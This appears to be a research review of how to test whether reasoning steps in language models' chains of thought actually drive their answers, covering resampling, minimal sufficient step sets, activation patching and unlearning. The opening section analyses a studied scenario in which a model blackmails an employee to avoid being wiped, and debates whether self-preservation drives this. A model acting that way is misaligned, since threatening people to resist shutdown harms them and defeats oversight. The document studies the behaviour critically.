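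This is good evidence that writing such sentences does little to cause the blackmail, but much weaker evidence about whether the model is acting to preserve itself. Kyle's affair is a reason to threaten Kyle only if Alex has some reason to stop the wipe, and the prompt largely supplies one by instructing the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. A model that has already taken this up doesn't need to write that its goal is survival, just as a model that has learned the rule about wet swimming suits can use it without stating it.

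Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, which had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. They take this as evidence that self-preservation isn't relevant to the decision. But adding a premise the model already has would also have no effect. They do call the result a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether current models act from self-preservation, because they examined only the text. A more direct test would change the prompt so that Alex knows about the affair but faces no wipe.

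The high scores for plans have a different problem, because the measure uses only runs in which similar content never reappears, and those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a sentence proposing to threaten Kyle might have no effect, with the model blackmailing him in 500 of 1,000 runs whether or not the sentence is included. If a similar sentence appears later in 90% of the runs with blackmail and 20% of the others, selecting the runs without one leaves 50 with blackmail and 400 without, so the blackmail rate seems to drop from 50% to 11%. This happens because almost any run that ends in blackmail will contain a plan to do it, so removing runs that contain the plan tends to remove the runs that end in blackmail.

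Repeated resampling reduces this problem because the experimenter keeps the text before the content returns instead of discarding the whole run. But the last continuation still counts only if the content does not return before the end. Selecting continuations this way usually makes a sentence look more important than it is. This could explain part of the result for plans, but it could explain the result for self-preservation only by cancelling out a real effect.

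### Inserting sentences the model would not write

Many experiments on chains of thought use text that the model didn't write, such as a mistake written by another model or a number someone altered. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters. They tried to deter blackmail, and the related behaviour of reporting Kyle's conduct to others, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, discussed consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the approach.

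Some of these sentences were handwritten, some came from another model's reasoning, and some came from the same model's reasoning in another run. A fourth kind came from sampling many continuations and choosing ones with the intended meaning, to get sentences that the model would plausibly write at that point. The first three kinds had almost no effect on the final decision. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

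They also classified how the model reacted in the next 128 characters, and repeated this on mathematics problems:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no reaction | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no reaction | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From the same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
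| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model was less likely to ignore a resampled sentence than a handwritten one, but only slightly more likely to change its plan immediately. The large difference in final decisions must therefore have developed later, perhaps because the model returned to its earlier plan after a handwritten sentence. On mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often.

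In a presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues said that unnatural sentences have a weak effect because the model treats them as irrelevant or as not its own, and then ignores or overrides them. There is limited support for the idea that models recognise foreign text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models were only slightly able to tell when someone had edited their reasoning, and were about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning. A model could still react to an odd sentence without being able to report that it is odd.

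Irrelevance seems a more likely explanation than authorship for the weaker effect of handwritten sentences. One of them, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go anywhere, while a resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to a speculative idea about Kyle's passcode just before it. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose sentences using the model's own token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. But separating relevance from authorship would require handwritten sentences that respond just as specifically to the preceding text.

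The result means that when editing text by hand has only a small effect, the edit may be poor and the answer may still depend on the original text. This concern applies most clearly to decisions like the one about blackmail. It applies less to the arithmetic errors that Lanham and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues inserted, because an altered number usually fits its context and models reacted readily to handwritten text in mathematics.

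### What resampling costs, and where it works

Resampling a chain of 100 sentences 100 times each takes 10,000 continuations, many of them long. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* used 50 continuations per step and still had to leave out thinking-mode responses with more than 600 steps (19% of the total). *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can predict which sentences are important with much less compute. Such probes can replace most of the resampling only if they also work on new tasks, because training them requires importance scores that someone has to compute first.

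The experiments also use few problems and scenarios. The *Thought Anchors* results come from ten problems of middling difficulty and the blackmail results from one scenario, although Macar and colleagues used related methods to study hints in prompts and the screening of résumés. Difficulty matters because a model that nearly always solves a problem will do so whichever sentence the experimenter replaces. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, and turning on the model's thinking mode raised that share to 61%. As models improve, resampling will therefore find fewer important sentences on any fixed set of problems, even if the models still need to write out their reasoning.

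Testing for independent reasons takes even more compute, because the experimenter has to keep two pieces of content out of the same run and resample again whenever either one returns.

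## Searching for sets of steps that are jointly enough

An approach that takes less compute is to leave the wording of the finished chain unchanged and remove steps one after another for as long as the model still reaches the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, by Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), does this for mathematics problems. They call the remaining steps a core reasoning subsequence, or core set. These steps are jointly enough for the answer, and the search could not drop any of them.

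### How the search works

Nikankin and colleagues studied five reasoning models on MATH-500 and HARP, a larger collection of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that the model solved with its reasoning and failed at least four times out of five without it, which rules out chains that are inert as a whole. During the search, a set of steps had to pass two tests:

- **Sufficiency.** The model sees the question and the chosen steps, and has to answer at once. It must be right in at least four of five runs. This is $v(S)$ for the correct answer, with a threshold of 0.8.
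- **Attainability.** The steps must read like something the model could have written. The measure is perplexity (PPL), which is high when a text surprises the model.

$$\text{attainability}(S) = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(S) - \text{PPL}(\text{full chain})}{\text{PPL}(\text{correct answer at once}) - \text{PPL}(\text{full chain})}$$

The full chain scores 1, the correct answer alone scores 0, and the threshold is again 0.8. Without this test, the single sentence "The answer is 540" would count as a core set.

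Before searching each chain, they first removed every "shortcut step", meaning one that states the answer or is enough on its own to produce it. They then cut the chain at the earliest point where the steps so far passed both tests. On HARP, this sufficient prefix averaged between 34% and 64% of the chain, depending on the model.

Removing shortcut steps excludes the simplest kind of redundancy. In the theatre example with two guidebooks, each step gives the total, so both would be removed and the other steps would not be enough to reach the answer. The researchers dropped such chains, which on HARP were about a third of the remaining chains for gpt-oss-20b and two thirds for the three DeepSeek models. The results therefore describe only chains in which the model can reach the answer by combining steps.

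The search then tries to remove one step. If the rest still passes both tests, the step stays out. Otherwise it goes back in, and the search may try it again later. The search ends when no single removal works. Nikankin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the order:

- **Random.** The search tries steps in random order.
- **Text-based.** Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the steps, discards those it thinks don't contribute, and ranks the rest by importance.
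- **Activation-based.** Gradients estimate how much a small change to one step's input values would alter the model's probabilities for a later step. The method works backwards from the last step, discards steps with little influence, and then tries to remove the least influential of the rest.

The average core set, as a percentage of the steps in the prefix, was:

| Problems and order | gpt-oss-20b | R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 14B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
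|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP, text-based | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| HARP, activation-based | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500, random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, text-based | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| MATH-500, activation-based | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |

The activation-based sets were smaller than the random ones in nine of the ten cases, but by only two to four percentage points, so most of the reduction comes from searching at all. Random removal found smaller sets for OLMo-3 on HARP, although the paper describes the activation-based sets as consistently the smallest. This exception may be a reporting error, because elsewhere the paper gives 20.1% for what seems to be the same activation-based figure. Gemini's rankings produced larger sets than random order every time.

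Five runs are too few to measure sufficiency well. A set with a true success rate of 60% will pass the four-out-of-five test about a third of the time, and the search can try removing the same step more than once. Some core sets are probably less sufficient than they appear, and retesting each final set with fresh runs would show how many.

Nikankin and colleagues tested single steps by changing them in four ways: deleting the step, replacing it with "Let me think..." and dots, paraphrasing it, and replacing its internal activations with their average across ten other chains. These changes mostly had no effect. The core sets fit their explanation that other steps make up for the loss. The search removes those other steps, and deleting a core step then makes the remaining set fail.

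### One set out of several

The paper defines the core set as the shortest set that passes both tests, but a greedy search like this one finds only *a* set that it can't reduce further. Suppose a model writes four steps about the theatre:

1. The stalls have 17 rows.
2. Each row in the stalls has 20 seats.
3. So the stalls hold 340 people.
4. The balcony holds 200 people.

Steps 3 and 4 are enough to produce the answer 540, and so are steps 1, 2 and 4. If the search removes step 3 first, it can't remove anything else, so it returns steps 1, 2 and 4. If it removes step 1 first, it can also remove step 2, and it returns steps 3 and 4. Every step belongs to a minimal sufficient set, so none is inert, but each search leaves out at least one.

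This example may also explain Gemini's poor results. A reader looking for the reasons behind the answer might discard step 3 because it follows from steps 1 and 2. The search would then have to keep both of those steps, although a model that needs only the number 340 can do without the rows and seats.

*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that minimal sets need not be unique and that whether a set is sufficient depends on the standard. One standard requires the set to preserve only the model's most likely answer, while another requires it to preserve the model's whole distribution of answers. A step that raises the probability of 540 from 80% to 95% is removable by the first standard but not necessarily by the second.

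Nikankin and colleagues say that using the sufficient prefix ensures they analyse a single path to the answer. It does rule out completely separate paths, as long as extra steps never hurt, because every sufficient set in the prefix must then include its last step. But both sets in the example include step 4, so several overlapping paths can remain. Cutting the chain can also separate two steps that together give the answer. If a model writes the number of rows, then the stalls total, then the seats per row, and then the balcony total, the prefix ends after the third fact. The stalls total is then removable, although it would give the answer together with the balcony total.

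The number of minimal sufficient sets can grow quickly when a chain repeats itself. If a solution needs ten intermediate results and the chain states each one twice, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such sets. A search returns one of them, and the other ten statements look dispensable. Real chains can repeat themselves far more than this. Zhai and colleagues describe an 86-step chain by DeepSeek-R1 about the domain of $\log x^2$, in which steps 2 to 86 rederive the same conclusion in about a dozen ways.

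A simple remedy is to repeat the random search many times, using a different order each time. Steps kept in every search are probably necessary, while those kept in only some have substitutes. Steps that are never kept may be inert, or the searches may have missed a set that contains them. Nikankin and colleagues ran different searches on the same chains but compared only the sizes of the resulting sets, not their overlap.

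### Predicting which steps survive

Nikankin and colleagues next trained probes to distinguish steps in the core sets from steps that the first stage of the activation-based search had discarded. They left out steps that only the second stage had removed, because these seemed to fall in between. Each probe used the model's internal values at one step. The probes were 80% to 84% accurate on balanced sets, where guessing would give 50%. A model computes these values before it writes any later steps, so a probe can predict a step's importance before the model uses that step.

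Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text of the steps, was right at most 60% of the time. The paper concludes that the activations contain more information about importance than the text does. Taken literally, this can't be correct, because the model computes its activations from the text. In another of the paper's experiments, a second model read the first model's chain, and probes on the second model's activations predicted the first model's labels just as well, so the text did contain the information, but Gemini did not extract it.

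Gemini also had a harder task. It received no examples, while the probes learned from many labelled steps. Gemini was asked whether later sentences would remain logically supported without the step, but the labels depended on what the model could do after the search had removed many other steps as well. A fairer comparison is ModernBERT, a smaller language model that the researchers trained on the same labels with the text as input. It did better than Gemini but worse than the probes.

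Some of the probes' advantage may come from how the researchers split the data. They assigned individual steps to the training and test sets, so steps from the same chain could end up in both. A probe could then predict that a step is removable because most steps in its chain are, without using any information about the step itself. This would help explain why probes on a randomly initialised model also did better than chance.

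The probes also provide indirect evidence about how arbitrary the labels are. They were right 75% to 83% of the time when trained on labels from the random search. If a fraction $f$ of those labels were as unpredictable as coin tosses, no probe could be right more than $1 - f/2$ of the time on average, so an accuracy of 80% implies that $f$ is at most about 40%. In a chain that stated every result twice, nearly all the labels would be coin tosses. Real chains seem to contain many steps that are kept or dropped whatever the search order, and possibly a large minority whose labels depend on it.

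A step's wording doesn't reliably show whether it is core or removable. "Let's compute vectors" was in a core set for gpt-oss-20b, while "Let's analyze" was removable.

### Support that a reader can find in the text

A core set shows what a model can do with certain steps, whether or not those steps justify the answer. Liu and colleagues instead start from justification and label a minimal supporting set for each step.

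They represent the support as a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from a set of steps. Arrows between pairs of steps can't distinguish linked from convergent support. In the hypergraph, one arrow from {18 rows, 30 seats per row} to 540 represents linked support, while two separate arrows, one from each guidebook's total, would represent convergent support. A sequence of arrows represents serial steps.

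However, the language model they use as a labeller chooses only one supporting set, $\sigma$, for each step, so each step has only one incoming arrow. Their hypergraph can therefore represent linked premises but not convergent ones.

For the answer, they split the model's dependence on its earlier steps into two parts. In simplified notation,

$$D_1 = D_{KL}\big[P(a \mid q, \text{all steps}) \,\|\, P(a \mid q, \sigma)\big]$$

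$$D_2 = D_{KL}\big[P(a \mid q, \sigma) \,\|\, P(a \mid q)\big]$$

$D_2$ measures how much the supporting set changes the model's prediction, and $D_1$ measures how much the other steps change it further. The unfaithfulness of the answer is $D_1/(D_1 + D_2)$. Calculating the same two amounts for every step and adding them up gives a score for the whole chain.

Because this score uses only one supporting set, a second reason counts as unfaithful if it adds confidence and has no effect on the score if it is only a backup. In the example with two hesitant recollections of the theatre's size, the probability of 540 was 0.10 without either step, 0.50 with the first and 0.95 with both. If the labeller decides that the first recollection is enough support, then $D_2$ is 0.51 and $D_1$ is 0.49, treating every answer other than 540 as one alternative. The answer counts as 49% unfaithful, although the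 model wrote down both of its reasons. In the example with two linked pairs, either pair alone gives a probability of 0.95, so $D_1$ is zero and the second pair does not affect the score.

To test the score, they gave Qwen3-30B-Instruct private hints and told it not to mention them. One hint was the model's own original answer, with a note that an expert considered it correct. Another was an outline of its original solution. They expected the first to increase the unfaithfulness of the answer and the second to increase that of the whole chain. The average scores were:

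| Problems | Part scored | No hint | Answer as hint | Outline as hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole chain | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole chain | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

(2WikiMultiHopQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.) The pattern fits their expectations, though most of the changes are small. It's less clear whether the score detected hidden dependence on the hint. $D_1$ measures dependence on other written steps, not on the prompt. If the hint stayed in the prompt during scoring, it could have made the answer easy to predict without any steps. That would shrink $D_2$, which could raise the ratio even if $D_1$ didn't increase.

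In a third test, the researchers used a hint that the model's original answer was wrong and looked at cases where the model then changed its answer. They report that both scores rose. For Qwen, all six increases were smaller than two combined standard errors. The effect was much clearer for Ministral-3-8B, whose answer score rose from 14.8% to 32.6%.

Liu and colleagues also measured inefficiency, the share of a model's total dependence that falls on steps with no path to the answer in the hypergraph. Telling Qwen to avoid unnecessary reasoning reduced inefficiency from 35.6% to 17.7% on MATH, and telling it to elaborate on unnecessary steps raised it to 48.5%. They then deleted the off-path steps and had the models answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and problem set, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point.

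This last result connects the text's support for an answer with what the models can do, since the steps that a labeller judged relevant were usually enough for the models to reach the answer. But a model that could answer without any reasoning would also have passed, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside the models' accuracy when given only the question. The result also doesn't show that the models needed the steps that were kept.

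Three language models that labelled the same MATH solutions agreed closely on which steps support which, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means identical labels. They agreed much more than the students did on German texts, but the solutions were tidier. Each solution had to consist of numbered steps, usually three to ten, with a stated subgoal and result. The models' agreement also doesn't show that there was only one supporting set, because all three may have picked the more conspicuous one.

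The measures worked better as training targets for efficiency than for faithfulness. Training Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions with off-path steps removed gave an inefficiency of 10.0% on MATH, compared with 16.8% for ordinary training on correct solutions. Training for faithfulness gave an unfaithfulness of 19.7%, compared with 19.8% for ordinary training.

### Information shared across many chains

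A third approach examines how steps and answers vary together across many versions of a problem. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed how to divide the information that several sources give about a target, a method called partial information decomposition. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, by Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), applies it to reasoning steps. For two steps $X$ and $Y$ and an answer $A$,

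$$I(A; X, Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}_X + \text{Uni}_Y + \text{Syn}$$

Redundant information is available from either step, unique information comes from only one of them, and synergistic information is available only from both together.

Halder and colleagues' main example has the steps $3x$ and $2y$ and the answer $3x + 2y$, with $x$ and $y$ drawn at random from the whole numbers below 100,000. The two steps together determine the answer, which carries about 18.7 bits of information. Either step alone gives about 2 bits, because it narrows the answer's range and fixes its remainder on division by 2 or 3. At least 14.5 bits are therefore synergistic. When they added random errors to one step, the estimated synergy and that step's unique information both fell.

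The decomposition solves a problem that also affects the interaction between two steps. Subtracting the separate information of each step from their joint information gives

$$I(A; X, Y) - I(A; X) - I(A; Y) = \text{Syn} - \text{Red}$$

Williams and Beer explain that this quantity can be negative because it mixes redundancy with synergy. It can also be zero when both are present. Suppose the answer consists of three random bits. Step 1 gives the first two, and step 2 repeats the second. Step 1 also contains the third bit in encrypted form, and step 2 contains the key. The steps then provide one bit each of unique, redundant and synergistic information, and the redundant and synergistic bits cancel out.

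Separating them requires a further definition. Halder and colleagues use one in which the unique information in $X$ is the least that $X$ could add to $Y$, given how each step relates to the answer separately:

$$\text{Uni}_X = \min_Q I_Q(A; X \mid Y)$$

The minimum is over all joint distributions $Q$ that preserve the relations between $X$ and $A$ and between $Y$ and $A$. The other three parts then follow by subtraction.

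Estimating these amounts for real reasoning requires many chains with matching steps, so they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each grade-school problem and its reasoning up to 50 times, changing only the numbers. An embedding model converted the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into lists of numbers, and an algorithm sorted each of these into 10 clusters. This leaves at most 50 examples, which is very few for estimating the probabilities of 1,000 possible combinations. In one example, going from 10 clusters to 20 nearly tripled the estimated synergy but didn't change the order of the four parts.

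They call a step repetitive if its redundant information sufficiently exceeds both its unique and its synergistic information. On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, this rule was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a rule based on text similarity. They also found that chains with more repetitive steps were longer, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.95 on grade-school problems. But their measure is a count of repetitive steps, so a longer chain has more chances to score highly.

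### Where synergy and linkage come apart

Synergy resembles linkage, and redundancy resembles convergence. Across many theatres, the number of rows and the number of seats per row give mostly synergistic information about the total number of seats, while two accurate guidebooks give purely redundant information about it. The swimming example also fits this comparison, because plastered hair gives about 0.21 bits of information about whether a guest has been swimming, and at least 0.18 of those bits are redundant with the wet swimming suit.

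But the match depends on what varies between versions of a problem. In one problem that Halder and colleagues use, Anthony gives half of his pencils to Brandon and three fifths of the rest to Charlie. If Anthony starts with 100, Brandon gets 50, Charlie gets 30, and 20 are left. A solution that subtracts both gifts from 100 uses them together. Across versions that change only the starting number, however, either gift alone determines the answer, so their information is entirely redundant. Halder and colleagues say that Charlie's step also contributes unique information because it introduces the three fifths. It would if the fraction varied, but a fraction that is the same in every version carries no information.

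The same applies to general rules. "A wet swimming suit implies that one has been swimming" may be essential to an argument, but if every sample contains it, its mutual information with the answer is zero, so a decomposition can completely miss one of two linked premises.

These amounts also don't measure effects on the model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the variants, and the estimates come from the text of the steps and answers. The model that wrote the original reasoning did not answer again with a step missing. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) argues that a decomposition of causes must start from a quantity measured under intervention, and proposes such a decomposition. This method could be applied to $v(S)$ to separate synergistic from redundant effects on a model's answer. It would be practical only for small groups of steps, because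 the number of ways causes can combine grows even faster than the number of subsets.

The pencil problem shows how the three approaches can give different verdicts on the same two steps:

| What someone examines | Method | Verdict on "Brandon gets 50" and "Charlie gets 30" |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that work when tested | Keep some steps and have the model answer again | Depends on the model; one that can solve the problem directly needs neither |
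| Support in the text | Read the solution | Linked, if it subtracts both from 100 |
| Association across samples | Change the starting number and compare the chains | Redundant, since either determines the answer |

All three verdicts can be correct at once, but only the first is about what the model's answer depends on. Even the first doesn't rule out preemption, because the model may have used a different set of steps when the whole chain was in place.

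## Editing the text versus editing the model's internal state

A model's reasoning may contain two sets of steps, each enough on its own to produce the answer. To find out which set the model used, an experimenter has to look at its activations, the values that each layer computes at each token.

Activation patching changes a model's activations directly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the activations at those positions carry information about the landmark. Both prompts ask for a location, so the test can't find the activations that represent the request for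 a location.

Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run shows which ones are necessary for the model's behaviour, and patching normal activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are sufficient to restore it. Both tests can miss relevant components, just as deleting a reasoning step or presenting it alone can miss relevant steps. If a component needs signals from two others (an AND gate), restoring only one signal has no effect. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), corrupting only one has no effect.

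*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on GPT-2 small. It classed the model's internal connections as AND gates if only the corrupting test found them, OR gates if only the restoring test did, and "ADDER" gates if both did. These correspond to linked, redundant and cumulative steps, respectively. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, while AND gates joined components with different functions. So a model can have redundancy in its activations as well as in its text.

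### Lookup chains with a predicted answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) patched steps that the model had written itself. Their prompts list facts about invented names, which the model can't know from training. Each fact says that some relation of X is Y, and the model has to follow two to six of them in a row. It writes a line for each lookup, such as "Step 2: Grunkum", and then the answer.

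For each step, they changed one fact in the prompt so that the lookup gave a different name, and saved the model's activations as it wrote that name. Then, in the original prompt and reasoning, they replaced one layer's activations at the original name with the saved ones and let the model continue from there. Other facts in the prompt lead from the new name to a specific final answer. A patch counts as successful only if the model gives that answer, which excludes patches that merely disrupt the model's reasoning.

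They also ran a text version of the test, in which they replaced the written name and let the model continue. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Intervention | Model gives the predicted alternative |
|---|---|
| Replace the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the name in the step, at layer 8 of 36 | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

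In a further control, the model answered with a name patched in from an unrelated problem in only 1% to 15% of cases. Patching a step worked in the early and middle layers but had no effect by layer 20, presumably because the name had already passed to later tokens in lower layers.

The prompt-fact patch, at 83%, is their estimate of the most that patching could achieve. They say that patching a step reaches about 96% of this ceiling, though 76.9 is 93% of 83. Text editing exceeds the ceiling, so the 83% limit applies to patching, not to how often the answer depends on the name.

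The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of patches and 67.6% of text edits. Its patching score fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. But Qwen3-1.7B's text-editing score was only 9 to 19 points above its patching score at every number of lookups, so it must also have fallen, from at least 77% to at most 49%. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format, compared with 224 for Qwen3-4B. It could easily use the changed step but get a later lookup wrong, and so miss the predicted answer. Counting the answers that were neither the original nor the predicted one, separately for each number of lookups, would show how much of the fall comes from such errors.

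### Do text edits overstate dependence?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two tests step by step on Qwen3-4B. They found that 111 steps changed the answer as predicted only under text editing and 14 only under patching, a gap of 11.4 points. They conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on steps, so its scores are upper bounds. One reason they give is that the model may just be rereading its edited transcript.

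A model can access its transcript only through the activations at the transcript's token positions. Editing a name in the text changes the activations at that name's position in every layer. A patch at layer 8 changes them only from that layer upwards, so the original name remains available to later tokens in the lower layers. The patch would then replace only one of two copies of the name and understate how much the answer depends on it.

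The results don't settle which explanation is right. Patching at layer 4 leaves fewer layers with the original name, but it raised the score only to 78.3%. If leftover copies explain the whole gap, most of them must be in the lowest layers. Some of the gap probably comes from imperfect patching, because when two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch covers only part of the name.

The gap was largest with two lookups (20.2 points) and smallest with six (6.6 points). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that text edits therefore mislead most on easy problems, where the reasoning is most fluent. But the patching score barely varied, so the gap narrowed because text edits became less effective on longer chains. This may be partly because the edits included the last step, which already names the answer (the 250 problems have only 750 earlier steps, fewer than the 873 text edits). When that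 step is edited, the model only has to copy the new name, and this is the case in half of the tests with two lookups but a sixth of those with six.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by returning to the 111 steps where only the text edit worked. They would take activations from the run in which the model wrote the alternative name itself and swap them into the lower layers, the upper layers or both, while holding the other layers at that position at their original values.

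| Explanation | Swap lower layers | Swap upper layers | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either set of layers can carry the name | Original answer | Original answer | Alternative |
| Later tokens read the name only from lower layers | Alternative | Original answer | Alternative |
| The text edit has an extra effect | Original answer | Original answer | Original answer |

Only the last row would support the claim that text edits overstate dependence. In that case, the edited name would have an effect that the same name lacks when the model writes it unprompted, perhaps because the edited name contradicts the prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the effects of patching components one at a time need not predict the effect of patching them together, so the joint swap is essential.

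Successful patches don't rule out a second carrier either. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that when several components carry the same content, patching new content into any one of them can change the output even though removing any one does not. So the new name may have overridden backups for some of the steps in the 76.9%.

### Making a model unlearn a step

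Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought leaves the model's knowledge intact. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that knowledge. They had four small open models write reasoning for multiple-choice questions. For each sentence of reasoning, they trained a separate copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely while keeping its predictions for other sentences close to the original model's. Each copy then answered the question without writing any reasoning. They counted a chain as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changed the answer.

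By this measure, between 22% and 71% of chains were faithful, depending on the model and the questions. Unlearning gave a higher figure than inserting a mistake into one written step in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on a set of science questions, unlearning changed 39.6% of answers and inserted mistakes changed 16.2%. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, unlearning changed 22.2% and inserted mistakes changed 49.7%.

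Here the text test usually gave the lower score, the reverse of the result for lookup chains. But the two methods measure different things. Unlearning tests whether the model's direct answer depends on the knowledge a sentence expresses. The answer could depend on that knowledge even if the written sentence has no effect, so neither score is an upper bound on the other.

Unlearning can also change an answer by damaging the model. Tutek and colleagues checked for this with 20 other questions from the same set, and between 0.5% and 5.2% of those answers changed after the model unlearned a step. General exam scores hardly moved. But a chain had about five steps, and an answer counted as changed if unlearning any one of them changed it. In the worst case, Mistral on sports questions, side effects of 5.2% per step would change 23% of answers over five independent attempts, about half of the reported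 45%. For Llama-3-8B on science questions, the same calculation gives 8%, which leaves most of the reported 39.6% unexplained.

Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound on faithfulness, partly because a model may have several valid ways to reach the answer, and unlearning one leaves the others. They also used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, which excludes cases where writing out the reasoning changed the answer. They chose factual questions because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

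Participants' ratings of how well each step supported the model's answer only weakly predicted which steps mattered. The ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the effect of unlearning. Excluding steps whose unlearning made the answer more likely raised this to 0.27.

### Answers that seem to bypass the text

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched all the reasoning at once. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, one layer at a time, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell. With $D_{\text{text}}$ for this drop and $D_{\text{control}}$ for the drop after patching the same number of random other tokens, their score is

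$$\text{CMI} = \frac{D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{control}}}{D_{\text{text}} + D_{\text{control}}}$$

or zero if the control drop is larger or both drops are tiny. On 20 StrategyQA questions, the average over layers ranged from 0.123 for a Phi model down to 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B.

This is the same Qwen3-4B whose answers followed 76.9% of the patched lookup steps. The tasks differ, since a model may have learned the answer to a general-knowledge question in training but can't have learned invented names. The StrategyQA "reasoning" also consisted of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, not text the model had written. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a score of zero at one layer may only mean that the model had already drawn information from the text at an earlier layer. The result is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-4B's answers don't depend on its own reasoning.

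*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) edited only text and provides better evidence of bypassing. It had 12 models fill in a structure, such as a marking checklist or a trace of a program's variables, from which a fixed rule gives the final answer. It then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. On three of the four tasks, models' answers matched the original structure about 20 percentage points more often than they matched both the original and the edited structure. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own program traces 74% of the time but followed edited traces only 17% of the time, probably because it could run the program itself. The models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them.

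When the models could pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, most of the gap disappeared. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule. But the tool also makes the task easier in another way, because the model only has to copy the edited structure rather than base its own answer on it. For the program traces, however, they conclude that the models were actively bypassing the text.

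In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched activations from a single reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer a GSM8K problem without writing out any reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with written reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led it to the right answer, even when the original reasoning had gone wrong. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 99.7%.

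These figures count the best result from patches at every reasoning token and about half of the layers. A control experiment replaced successful patches with random values of the same size, and 20.7% still produced the right answer. The sample of 100 problems had about 65,000 successful patches, so random values worked about 130 times per problem on average. Unless those successes were concentrated in a few problems, a search using random values would also have solved many problems.

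After the patch, Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which was hardly better than without a patch. Many of the patches may therefore have worked by making the model start reasoning rather than by supplying a solution hidden in the activations. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that tokens from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, which fits this explanation.

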